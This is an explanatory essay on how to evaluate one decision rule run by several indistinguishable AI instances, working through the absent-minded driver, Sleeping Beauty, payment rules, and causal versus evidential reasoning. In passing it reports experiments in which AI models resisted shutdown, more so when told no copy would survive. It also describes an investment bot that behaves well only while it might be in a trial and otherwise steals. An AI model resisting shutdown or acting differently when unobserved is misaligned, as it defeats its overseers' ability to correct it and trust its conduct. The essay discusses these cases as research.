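# How to score one decision made by several identical AI instances that cannot tell themselves apart

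## Why is it unclear how often one decision should count?

An AI system usually runs as several instances, each a running copy that makes a choice at one point in time. Instances that run the same software on the same input cannot tell which of them they are. Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, usually starts from one agent whose one choice has one set of consequences. But with identical instances, one decision rule produces several actions, so anyone judging the rule must first decide whether the results of those actions count once, several times, or only when all the actions agree.

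The difficulty is older than AI. Game theorists have studied forgetful decision makers since the 1950s. The best-known examples are the absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty. The driver cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit. Experimenters wake Sleeping Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug erases her memory of each waking. Software makes such cases common. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. Three months later, the household learns from the FBI that its network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. They ask whether the law should treat the assistant and its copies as one agent or eighteen, and whom a court should hold responsible. In decision theory, the question of how to count arises earlier, when a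 designer chooses the rule that all eighteen will follow.

### How one system becomes many instances

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to model an AI system as having imperfect recall, even though computers have ample memory. A decision maker has imperfect recall if at some point it forgets information it had or an action it took earlier.

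Users deploy the same source code in many settings at once, and the copy in one setting lacks the information that the copy in another has just received. A system may also run across many machines and act at one without the information it had at another. If a tester runs the system in simulation before release, the released instance will have no record of what the simulated one did. In very large games such as poker, programs solve a simplified version of the game, which can make the player forget earlier information.

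Designers also make systems forget on purpose. Tewolde and colleagues borrow the example of a driving assistant that takes over whenever the human driver makes a major error. To act well, the assistant has to estimate how good the driver is in general, but it is not allowed to store information about the driver, so it starts each intervention with no memory of earlier ones. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People will hesitate to tell it their HIV status unless it deletes what it learns about those it turns down. The paper also mentions that a forgetful agent might help inventors, who risk losing an idea when they reveal it to secure funding.

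Forgetting can even leave an agent better off. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a customer tries out an investment bot in a free trial and then decides whether to hand over her money. A bot that remembers whether the trial is over does best to behave well during the trial and steal the money afterwards. The customer foresees this and doesn't invest. A bot that cannot tell whether it is in the trial risks exposure if it cheats, so it cooperates throughout. The customer therefore trusts it, and both end up better off.

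### What makes instances the same

Two actions may come from "the same system" in one sense but not in another. They may come from identical weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training, or from weights that developers have fine-tuned differently from the same original model. They may share a context, which is the text a model has before it when it produces its output, or come from separate contexts with access to the same notes. They may also share a reward in training. For example, a developer could give two instances of one model different halves of a mathematical problem and reward both for the combined answer, so that they share weights and a reward but not a context. One model could play red, blue and green in a board game within a single context, with a separate reward for each colour. Or the models of two companies could take turns writing replies and receive one reward,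 as if they were a single player.

How often one decision should count depends mainly on whether the instances share a policy and the same information. A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, that determines an instance's action for each thing it may observe. Two instances that run the same policy and observe the same thing share one decision, wherever they run. If their inputs differ in a way that the policy responds to, they may act differently. Shared reward instead affects whose gains and losses belong in the sum.

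Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should count AI agents by their goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law must treat the twins as two agents. If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's wrongdoing, and only punishing both will have any effect.

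It is uncertain whether AI models care about their copies in either way. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments from July 2025 by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Palisade added a statement to the prompt that the computer hosted the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted it more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a hint that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This evidence is thin because the added statement also made the shutdown sound final, and a model could respond to that without any stance towards its copies.

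### Trees, memory and plans

Game theory represents a decision problem as a tree that starts at a root, branches wherever chance or the decision maker acts, and ends in leaves, each with a payoff. Suppose someone tosses a coin out of sight and asks a player to guess how it fell. The tree has two decision points, one after heads and one after tails. A group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart, like these two, is called an information set. A policy sets the same action probabilities at every point in an information set, so the player can follow "say heads with probability 0.7" but not "say heads whenever the coin fell heads".

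The guesser lacks information but has forgotten nothing. A player has perfect recall if, for every decision point in any one information set, the player has passed through the same information sets and taken the same actions to get there. *Conditional Recall* (2025) splits this condition into three independent parts: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them.

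*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a penalty taker who picks left or right before the whistle, forgets her pick, and picks again just before the kick. The shot succeeds only if the two picks agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she picks evenly at random each time, her picks disagree half the time, and those shots fail whatever the goalkeeper does. If she always picks left, her picks always agree, but she becomes predictable.

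Absentmindedness is the kind of imperfect recall in which one run passes through the same information set more than once, so the player, unlike the penalty taker, doesn't know which of her picks she is making. The same paper has an example with three successive decision points that look alike. At each, the player can continue or exit. Continuing twice and then exiting yields 6, and every other outcome yields 0. If c is the probability of continuing and e = 1 − c that of exiting, the expected payoff is 6c²e. Always continuing or always exiting yields 0. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which yields an expected payoff of 6 × 4/9 × 1/3 = 8/9.

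The quantity 6c²e is an ex ante value: the expected payoff of a policy, as one would compute it before any instance runs. To find it for any tree, take each leaf z, multiply its payoff u(z) by the probabilities of all the chance moves and actions on the path to it, and add up the results:

V(policy) = Σ u(z) · P(z | policy).

When a path crosses one information set several times, the same probability enters the product several times, which is why c is squared in 6c²e. These higher powers are also why randomising can help. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a single decision maker with perfect recall never has a strict reason to randomise, whereas one with imperfect recall may need to. They describe a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones, out of contact with its developer for a day at a time. If the developer wants to learn what users like, a policy that shows everyone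 the same content teaches him very little. He learns more from a policy that has each phone choose its content at random.

Players who know how many actions have gone before cannot be absentminded, because this count lets them tell apart any two decision points on one path (*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, 2026). That paper covers only games in which players have this count. Milder forgetting can remain. According to *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), any game without absentmindedness can be transformed so that a player forgets only her own past actions.

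Ex ante value measures a plan as a whole. An instance that is already running has to choose only what to do now, and there are two rival theories of how to choose. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it causes. An instance using CDT holds the actions of all other instances fixed and asks what difference its own action makes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what is likely given that the agent does it. An instance using EDT assumes that all identical instances will do as it does and compares the outcomes on that assumption.

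### The coin case

A small example shows how much the counting matters. An organiser tosses a fair coin and starts one instance of an AI system if it lands heads, or two if it lands tails. No instance learns how the coin landed or whether another instance exists. Each can accept or decline a bet on tails. Each accepted bet loses 10 on heads and wins 6 on tails, while declining wins and loses nothing. All gains and losses are pooled.

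All the decision points look alike, so a policy is a single number, the probability p of accepting. If the organiser starts two instances, each randomises separately, so both accept with probability p², exactly one accepts with probability 2p(1 − p), and neither accepts with probability (1 − p)². The instances' joint action is the list of what each of them does in one run.

On heads, there is one instance, which accepts with probability p and loses 10 if it does. Heads comes up half the time, so this case contributes −5p to the ex ante value. On tails, there are two instances, and "pays 6 on tails" does not specify how much enters the purse when both accept or when only one does. A payment rule specifies how their joint action determines the payoff, and four such rules are natural.

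Suppose first that the organiser pays 6 for every acceptance on tails, so two acceptances bring in 12. The expected number of acceptances on tails is 2p, so tails contributes ½ × 6 × 2p = 6p. Subtracting the expected loss of 5p on heads gives an ex ante value of p. This is highest when p = 1, so the best policy is always to accept, for an expected gain of 1. Bets work this way when many instances place them separately, each with its own stake.

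The organiser may instead pick one of the two instances at random and settle only that instance's bet. The chosen instance has accepted with probability p. Tails now contributes ½ × 6p = 3p, and the ex ante value is 3p − 5p = −2p, so the best policy is to decline.

Under an all-accept rule, the purse receives 6 on tails only if both instances accept, as when a project needs the consent of every reviewer. That happens with probability p², so the ex ante value is 3p² − 5p. This is negative for every p above 0, so declining is again best. Certain acceptance loses 2 on average. Accepting with probability 5/6 is slightly worse, at about −2.08, because sometimes only one instance accepts and the purse doesn't receive the 6.

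Under an any-accept rule, the purse receives 6 on tails if at least one instance accepts, and a second acceptance adds nothing. At least one instance accepts with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², so tails contributes 6p − 3p² and the ex ante value is p − 3p². The slope, 1 − 6p, is zero at p = 1/6, where the value reaches its maximum of 1/12. Always accepting loses 2, and always declining yields nothing.

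| Payment rule | Paid on tails if one accepts | Paid on tails if both accept | Ex ante value | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every acceptance | 6 | 12 | p | 1 |
| One instance drawn at random | 3 on average | 6 | −2p | 0 |
| Only if all accept | 0 | 6 | 3p² − 5p | 0 |
| Once if any accepts | 6 | 6 | p − 3p² | 1/6 |

The two payments in the table determine how the ex ante value depends on p. If the purse receives a when one instance accepts and b when both do, that value is −5p + p(1 − p)a + ½p²b. The p² terms cancel exactly when b is twice a, that is, when the second acceptance adds as much as the first. This is true when the organiser pays for every acceptance and also under the random draw, which halves the amounts.

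The table also shows that an instance that always accepts gets −2 under the random draw, the all-accept rule and the any-accept rule, since each combines a loss of 10 on heads with a gain of 6 on tails. Always accepting is a good policy only under the rule that pays for every acceptance. The all-accept and any-accept rules give different results when the instances randomise and their actions don't match, which the all-accept rule counts as worthless and the any-accept rule counts as a full success.

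The coin, the instances and their information were the same in all four calculations. We can't determine whether the instances should accept or decline until someone states the payment rule.

### Are duplicates absentminded?

The coin case doesn't specify whether the two instances on tails run one after the other, with a memory wipe between them, or at the same time. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, the wakings happen one after the other. Monday's waking comes before Tuesday's in the same run, and Beauty can't tell them apart, so a single run passes through one information set twice, which is called absentmindedness. In a variant philosophers have considered, the experimenters respond to tails by creating a perfect duplicate of Beauty, and the duplicate wakes on Tuesday in her place. *Doppelgänger Changes the Game*, an article in the journal *Episteme*, argues that this variant is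 a different type of decision problem, with imperfect recall but without absentmindedness.

In standard game theory, an information set belongs by definition to one player, and the original and her duplicate are two players. A tree that puts Monday's waking and the duplicate's waking into one information set is therefore ill-formed. The article instead proposes a pair of trees. The original is player 1 and the duplicate is player 2 in one tree, and their roles are swapped in the other. On waking, neither player can tell which tree she is in, so each has her own information set containing points from both trees. No run passes through either set twice, so there is no absentmindedness. Recall is still imperfect, because the original knew on Sunday who she was and no longer knows when she wakes. Since the argument depends on who the players are and not on the day of the week, it should also apply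 to instances that run at the same time.

The literature on AI agents tends to define players differently. Tewolde and colleagues hold that it can be useful to treat a whole family of instantiations as a single agent. On that reading, parallel instances meet the definition of absentmindedness, though for a slightly artificial reason. A game tree shows one move at a time, so it must place even simultaneous moves in sequence, and the path where the coin lands tails contains both. Whether the definition applies therefore depends on what counts as a player. Separate players are a natural choice for two people with separate lives, but a less natural one for two instances that share a policy and a payoff.

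In *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, Schwarz holds that even the original problem is a kind of splitting, because if the coin lands tails, Beauty's state of mind on Sunday has two successors, one on Monday and one on Tuesday. He says he seems to be alone in this view. If he is right, forgetting and duplication call for the same treatment, and the *Episteme* article is wrong to separate them.

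The dispute does not affect the four ex ante values. Identical instances have no basis for choosing different probabilities, so each accepts with the same probability p. The chance that both accept is therefore p², whether the tree assigns them to one player or to two.

Beliefs are more sensitive to the choice of tree. The rule called thirding weights each possible world by how many decision points in it look like the present one. In the original problem, it gives heads a probability of 1/3. If a single path holds the original and two duplicates on tails, the probability of heads falls to 1/4, and more duplicates lower it further. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. In the article's trees, each run contains only one waking for each player, so a thirder can stay at 1/3 however many duplicates there are.

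The relation between CDT and EDT also depends on the classification. Berker and colleagues note that without absentmindedness the two theories have the same equilibria, where an equilibrium is a policy that the player has no reason to leave at any information set. Counting the duplicates as separate players would therefore remove the difference only formally, because an instance that follows EDT will still take its own choice as evidence of what its twin does, even if the tree lists the twin as another player. Where the theories still differ, the instance and its designer can disagree. Cremin's *Sleeping Newcomb* studies games in which an agent is unsure of its position within a single play. In these games, an agent that reasons locally, with thirding, can arrive at a different policy from the one that planning in advance would select.

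## Why can the best plan look wrong to the instance that carries it out?

The standard example of an agent at odds with its own plan is the absent-minded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). Because of his poor memory, he can't tell at an intersection whether it is the first or the second, and he knows this when he makes his plan.

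The driver is one person who acts at two moments, but the example also fits many agents. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a reading from the 1950s in which the decision maker is an organisation. Its agents have the same interests, act at different times and follow one simple set of instructions.

Since both intersections look alike, a policy is again a single number, the probability p of continuing. The driver exits at the first intersection with probability 1 − p and gets 0. He reaches the second and exits there with probability p(1 − p), for 4, and he passes both with probability p², for 1. The ex ante value is therefore

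V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff has slope 4 − 6p, so it peaks at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection is almost as good and yields 1.25. A driver who cannot randomise must choose between always exiting, which yields 0, and always continuing, which yields 1. His best plan is therefore to continue to the motel and give up on getting home.

### Second thoughts at the intersection

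Suppose the driver has no coin and has planned always to continue. When he comes to an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him through both. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first and 4 at the second, or 2 on average. If he continues, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. Exiting now looks twice as good as the plan he made at the bar. Yet his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing, since he already knew that he would come to an intersection.

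If he acted on this thought, he would get 0, because he would have the same thought at the first intersection and exit there. If he notices this, he reasons in a circle. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first intersection, where he should continue. But if he plans to continue, he could be at either intersection, and then exiting looks better. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two principles of rationality. One is that an agent doesn't need to revise a best plan unless its information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always maximise its expected payoff given its beliefs.

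Letting the driver randomize doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose he believes he has been following a plan of continuing with probability q at each intersection. He always reaches the first intersection, and he reaches the second with probability q. The odds that he is at the first rather than the second are therefore 1 to q, so the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + q). With the best plan, q = 2/3, that probability is 3/5.

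The driver now considers a new probability p, which he assumes he will follow from here on. If he is at the first intersection, this is worth 4p − 3p², as it was at the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

[(4p − 3p²) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q),

and the p that maximises it is (4 − 3q)/6. For q = 2/3 this comes to 1/3. The driver planned to continue two times in three and now wants to continue one time in three.

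If he adopts 1/3, he has to revise his beliefs, because a driver who continues less often is more likely to be at the first intersection. The formula then gives 1/2, then 5/12, and so on in ever smaller steps towards 4/9. Only at 4/9 would he keep his plan after reconsidering it. He then exits with probability 5/9, and his expected payoff before setting out is 32/27, or about 1.19. That is about 0.15 less than under the plan he made at the bar.

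### Where the joint action counts twice

The loss comes from counting what happens at the second intersection twice, once in each term in the square brackets above. In 4p − 3p², the driver imagines that he is at the first intersection and that his present choice also settles what he does at the second. In q(4 − 3p), he imagines that he is already at the second.

The slope of the bracketed expression shows this term by term. It is

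(4 − 3p) − 3p − 3q.

The first part, 4 − 3p, is the benefit of continuing at the first intersection, because it is the expected payoff for a driver who reaches the second. Continuing at the second intersection lowers the payoff from 4 to 1, a loss of 3. The driver gets there with probability p, which gives −3p. The last term, −3q, counts the same loss again for the possibility that he is already there. When p and q are equal, the slope is 4 − 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9. Without one of the two identical loss terms, the slope is 4 − 6p, as it was at the bar, and the answer returns to 2/3.

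The driver can also count too often by letting his present choice determine his beliefs, on the ground that he has presumably been choosing the same way all along. Then q equals p from the start, and he maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). The best p is about 0.53, which makes the trip worth about 1.28 ex ante. Milano and Perea defend this answer in one of their two proposed resolutions, and claim that only such a driver is immune to a series of bets that is sure to lose him money. But the numerator counts the payoff of the whole trip once for each intersection he reaches, and the denominator is the expected number of intersections, so the formula gives the average payoff per intersection. That average is the right quantity for a bet offered at every intersection, but not for the trip, because the driver gets home at most once.

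### One intersection at a time

*Games and Economic Behavior* published the driver's story in 1997 with several replies. In the most emphatic reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) find the example worthwhile but the analysis questionable. (Their first version had called the analysis unsound.) They hold that a driver at one intersection determines only what he does at that intersection. He knows that he reasons the same way at both, but he can't choose his action at one while he is at the other.

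On this view the driver takes q as given at the other intersection and decides only whether to continue or exit at this one. The odds that he is at the first intersection rather than the second are 1 to q, so he weights the payoffs at the first by 1 and those at the second by q, leaving out the common factor 1/(1 + q). Exiting yields 0 at the first and 4 at the second, for a weighted total of 4q. If he continues at the first, he will exit at the second with probability 1 − q and reach the motel with probability q, which is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. Continuing at the second yields 1, which adds q, so the weighted total for continuing is 4 − 2q.

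Continuing and exiting are worth the same when 4 − 2q = 4q, so q = 2/3. Each is then worth 8/3, or 8/5 after division by 1 + q. Continuing is better if q is lower, and exiting is better if q is higher. The best plan, q = 2/3, is therefore the only one that gives the driver no reason to deviate. With q = 4/9, for example, continuing is worth 28/9 and exiting 16/9 before the division, so the driver would want to continue.

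Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this test, treating the driver as a set of separate selves, and had proved that every ex ante optimal policy passes it. They doubted that it was the only reasonable test. The test has three weaknesses.

At q = 2/3, continuing for certain, exiting for certain and every mixture of the two are worth the same to the driver, so the calculation gives him no reason to pick 2/3. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* asks how his reasoning could then output 2/3 at all. Aumann and colleagues can answer that he chose it at the bar, since they hold that he can coordinate his actions only there. But then he is following the plan, and his reasoning at the intersection shows only that he has nothing to gain by departing from it.

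In other problems, poor plans also pass a test that changes only one action at a time. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of a player who, like the penalty taker, picks left or right twice and forgets the first pick. Picking right both times is best, but picking left both times also passes, because switching one pick gives a worse result and the test never switches both.

The reply also depends on randomising. If the driver has no random device and plans always to continue, then q = 1, and the formulas give 4 for exiting and 2 for continuing. Dividing by 1 + q gives 2 and 1, the values in the original paradox. The original argument never assumed that the present choice fixes both actions, so the double counting that leads to 4/9 cannot explain it. The driver's mistake there is to compare his plan with "exit here and continue at the other one", a joint action that no policy of his can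 reliably produce. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their answer to the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein insist that the example has its full force without randomising. Aumann and colleagues had thought this version less interesting. But a driver doesn't always have a random device, and being rational means choosing well among the options one has.

### One driver or two agents?

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Gilboa attributes the paradox to how the decision tree is drawn, and argues that decision problems can and should be set up so that no path crosses the same information set twice. He replaces the driver with two agents who share one payoff. Chance decides which of them acts at the first intersection, and neither knows which intersection he is at or controls the other. The *Episteme* article on duplicates uses the same device for Sleeping Beauty.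 Gilboa's game has only one equilibrium in which both agents behave alike, and in it each continues with probability 2/3.

Gilboa's version also has an equilibrium in which the two agents behave differently: one always exits and the other always continues. They get 0 if the one who exits comes first and 4 if he comes second, for an average of 2, which is more than any policy can earn for a single driver. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem. This equilibrium also explains the 2 in the original paradox, because the driver who expects 2 from exiting is valuing his trip as if he were one of two agents who had divided the roles between them.

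Lipman (1997) says in *More Absentmindedness* that Gilboa's argument is essentially the same as that of Aumann and colleagues. The arithmetic supports him, since a Gilboa agent who gets a turn also gives odds of 1 to q and holds the other action fixed. Lipman objects to the assumption, common in the debate, that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation. He describes a driver who assumes that whatever policy he picks now will also apply at any later intersection, and who therefore gets 4/9.

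People can divide the roles if they play together repeatedly. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, report that Huck and Müller tested Gilboa's two-agent game on human subjects in 2002. Behaviour came close to the randomised equilibrium when the experimenters kept drawing new pairs at random. When the same two people stayed together, their shared history made them different enough to coordinate, and one came to exit while the other continued.

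Deck and Sarangi needed subjects who truly forget to test the single-driver case. They approached students in busy places such as the student union and gave them handheld computers. Every five seconds, subjects chose "stay" or "exit" on a road map while matching letters for money. Each map appeared twice, and the second choice counted for the second exit. Later, the subjects took a memory test and then programmed a car with a single instruction for both exits. A substantial number behaved as in the paradox.

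This evidence is weaker than it seems, because subjects could randomise on the road but not when they programmed the car. One of the maps paid 1 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 at the end, which is the driver's problem with 1 added to every payoff. The best policy is again to continue with probability 2/3. Without randomising, the best instruction was "stay". Someone who programmed "stay" but sometimes exited on the road may have been randomising, as the best policy requires.

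### What a plan tells the later self

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, also limits what an agent can change midway, but for a different reason. In his view, a plan specifies both what the agent should do and what it should believe, at each later point, about what came before.

His example, retold here with a coin, has no absentmindedness. A woman can take 3 and stop, or take 2 and watch the toss. Once she has seen it, she can keep the 2 or stake it on a guess of "left" or "right", but she will have forgotten how the coin fell by the time she guesses. She ends with 5 if she guesses "left" after heads, 6 if she guesses "right" after tails, and nothing if her guess is wrong. Her best plan is to keep the 2 after heads and to stake it on "right" after tails, for an average of 4.

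If the coin lands heads, she would like to stake the 2 after all and guess left, for 5. Battigalli says that she can't bring this about, because when she guesses, she won't notice that she departed from her plan. She will conclude that the coin fell tails and guess right. In his view, an agent who reviews a plan can change only the present action and the actions at points that the original plan would never have reached. Every ex ante optimal plan passes this review, including the driver's 2/3. Some worse plans also pass, such as staking the 2 only after heads and always guessing left, which averages 3.5 but gives her nothing to improve when she reviews it.

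Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for teams whose members cannot communicate, but they deny that losing information always prevents new orders from getting through. They imagine an officer on a battlefield who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still signal whether to fire. Similarly, a person might forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion she drew from it. So whether the driver at the first intersection can commit the driver at the second to a decision depends on what signals or memories can pass between them, which the story leaves out.

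Another proposal of this kind, by Halpern in the same issue of the journal, lets the driver reconsider his whole policy, but only at the first intersection. The driver then repeats the calculation he made at the bar and gets 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to justify. A driver who wants to change his plan might infer that this is his first chance to do so, but they see no reason why a driver who is content with his plan should rule out being at the second intersection.

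### What is the trip worth halfway?

Even a driver who sticks to 2/3 values the trip at 4/3 when he is at the bar and at 8/5 when he reaches an intersection, although he knew he would get there. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, point out that at the bar he would have thought 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but he would refuse it once he is on the road.

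This can leave him worse off. Suppose someone offers him 1.5 at every intersection. He would get 1.5 by always accepting, but if he compares the offer with 8/5, he refuses each time and gets only 4/3 on average from the trip.

Grove and Halpern argue that the expected value of a game in mid-play is not well defined under absentmindedness without further assumptions. They compare two ways of weighting the possibilities. The first gives each run its full probability at every intersection it passes, so a run that passes both counts twice, and the expected value comes to 8/5. The second divides a run's probability equally among its intersections, which keeps the value at 4/3. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, concludes that the paradox depends on the first kind of weights, which correspond to answering 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and disappears for anyone who answers 1/2.

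However, which beliefs are right depends on what the driver takes himself to control. The divided weights give a probability of 2/3 that he is at the first intersection. If he then reasons as Aumann and colleagues recommend, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would leave the best plan. Although giving long runs double weight is a mistake in valuing the trip, a driver who changes one action at a time needs that double weight.

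In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show a case in which 8/5-style weights and a change of mind are both justified. A passenger with no memory sits in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. Before the start, and again at each intersection, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the start, the probability that it will is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection, he puts the probability at 1/3, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average.

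He should refuse at the start and buy at every intersection. With probability 1/2 the car leaves at the first and he loses $30. With probability 1/4 it leaves at the second and he loses $60. With probability 1/4 it passes both, and his two tickets, which cost $60, pay $200. On average he gains $5. The tickets are worth buying because he buys a second one only if the car reaches the second intersection, when he might still win. Each ticket pays separately, as each acceptance does in the coin case when the organiser pays for all of them, but arriving home pays only once, however many intersections he has passed.

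### Can a change of action be a one-off?

Aumann and colleagues wrote that a driver would need some mysterious psychic process to control what happens at an intersection where he isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein respond by asking what psychic process convinces a driver that his change of mind is an isolated event and no evidence of what he will do when identical circumstances return. An agent that uses EDT would ask the same question, while Aumann and colleagues' driver reasons as CDT prescribes.

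They then offer a version in which the driver does control the later intersection. At each intersection, he runs a computer program that works out the rational policy, then prompts him to type Y or N. If he types Y, the program carries out its result. If he types N, it erases itself, and a simpler program takes over from then on, continuing with some fixed probability. One would expect a rational driver with a rational program always to type Y.

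Suppose the program's answer is 2/3 and the replacement continues with probability 1/3. A driver who believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection values Y at 8/5 and N at 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 9/5, so he types N. But a driver who types N every time he is asked also types it at the first intersection, which makes his trip worth only 1. The only program output that is safe from every such offer is 4/9.

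The keyboard changes the decision problem, so the example is less damaging to the best plan than it looks. An N typed at the first intersection stays in force at the second, so it works as a small memory. If the driver types N with probability n, his ex ante value is 4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3. This peaks at 1.375 when n = 1/4, slightly above the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y. Always typing Y is therefore not the best policy for a driver with this keyboard, and his temptation to type N was partly sound. Battigalli made a remark about his own example that also applies here. If an agent can influence what it will do later, the tree should include that ability, which makes it a different tree.

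Piccione and Rubinstein do not resolve the paradox. They don't find it surprising that it disappears once someone adds specific assumptions about what the driver controls, but they note that eminent scholars have added quite different assumptions. They do not dispute what the driver should do, and their first paper calls commitment to the ex ante optimal policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

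### Choosing a policy without knowing the place

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong, Wei Dai asks why the economists did not simply let the driver recall or recompute the best plan at each intersection and carry it out. Updateless decision theory, which was under discussion on the site at the time, prescribes this approach. The agent chooses the policy that was best from the outset and still judges policies from that starting point after it learns that its turn has come.

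The post presents the story as a short computer program. The program calls the agent's decision procedure once for the first intersection and, if the answer isn't "exit", once more for the second. It gives the procedure a fresh random input each time and records a single payoff at the end, because the driver makes only one trip. The agent looks for the procedure with the highest average payoff and finds that it should answer "exit" on a third of its inputs. The program never uses the probability that the driver is at the first intersection.

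On this reading, the driver controls the output of a procedure wherever it runs. That gives him more control than Aumann and colleagues allow, but the action at the second intersection still doesn't count twice, because he never adds up separate cases for where he might be. The pure version isn't a problem either. Without random inputs, the only procedures are "always exit", which yields 0, and "always continue", which yields 1.

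Many readers will feel that something is missing, because a person at an intersection can sensibly wonder where he is, and this method gives him no answer. Wei Dai suggests that such a solution may have seemed too alien for humans, and that the economists were not thinking of an AI that can modify itself to use any decision theory it wants. The missing belief matters less in practice than one might expect. To decide about the passenger's tickets, one can add a line to the program that charges $30 at each intersection and pays out for each ticket at the end, and then compare the averages. The driver also doesn't have to remember what he decided at the bar, because he can work out 2/3 again at any intersection if he knows the road and the payoffs.

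## Which beliefs fit which decision rule?

Wei Dai's method chooses a policy for the driver without assigning probabilities to where he is. An instance that reasons from its own position needs beliefs about which decision point it has reached. It also needs a view about which actions its choice settles, and CDT and EDT differ on this. If its beliefs don't fit its decision theory, the instance will abandon a plan that was best at the outset.

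Philosophers have studied these beliefs mainly through Adam Elga's 2000 version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes on Monday. She wakes again on Tuesday only if a fair coin lands tails, and she cannot tell the two wakings apart. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

Elga first gave a short argument for each of two answers, as Abramowitz recounts in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025). The argument for 1/2 is that the coin is fair and waking tells Beauty nothing new, since she already knew she would wake. The argument for 1/3 is that if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads. Elga went on to argue for 1/3 and David Lewis for 1/2, and philosophers now call the two camps thirders and halfers.

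Repeating the experiment does not settle whether Beauty's credence in heads should be a third or a half. If she says "heads" every time she wakes, she is right at about a third of her wakings but in about half of the experiments. Thirders and halfers disagree about how often a waking should count, much as the payment rules in the coin case differ in how often they count an acceptance.

### Thirding and double halving

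Both answers need a general rule before they can apply to other cases. Tewolde and colleagues define one of each kind for any decision tree. Suppose an agent follows some policy and finds itself in information set I. Let P(h) be the probability that a run reaches decision point h under this policy, and let N(I) be the sum of P(h) over all the points in I, which is the expected number of visits to I. Thirding gives each point in I the probability

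P(at h | I) = P(h) / N(I).

Double halving gives probabilities to whole runs. Let R(I) be the probability that a run reaches I at least once. A run that passes through I and ends in leaf z gets the probability

P(run to z | I) = P(z) / R(I),

and a run that never passes through I gets 0.

Beauty reaches each of her three possible wakings with probability 1/2, so N(I) is 3/2 and thirding gives each waking a probability of 1/3. She wakes at least once in every run, so R(I) is 1 and heads keeps its probability of 1/2 under double halving. The numbers are the same in the coin case. Without absentmindedness, no run reaches I more than once, so N(I) equals R(I) and the two rules agree.

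Double halfers are called "double" because they put heads at 1/2 both before and after the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday. They don't change their answer because she wakes on Monday whichever way the coin lands. After the same news, a thirder moves from 1/3 to 1/2, and Lewis moved from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Four pairings in the coin case

Suppose the organiser of the coin case pays for every acceptance, and each acceptance loses L on heads and wins W on tails. Always accepting loses L on heads and wins 2W on tails, so its ex ante value is positive if ½ × 2W is more than ½ × L, which means W/L must exceed 1/2. In the original example, W is 6 and L is 10, so the ratio is 0.6.

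An instance may combine either decision theory with either belief rule:

| Decision theory and beliefs | Expected gain from accepting | Accepts if W/L is above |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | ⅔W − ⅓L | 1/2 |
| EDT with double halving | ½ × 2W − ½L | 1/2 |
| CDT with double halving | ½W − ½L | 1 |
| EDT with thirding | ⅔ × 2W − ⅓L | 1/4 |

CDT with thirding and EDT with double halving both accept exactly the bets that are good ex ante. If the coin lands tails, there is a second instance, whose gain must be counted once. Thirding counts it by giving tails twice the probability of heads, while EDT includes it in the payoff because each instance assumes that its twin accepts too.

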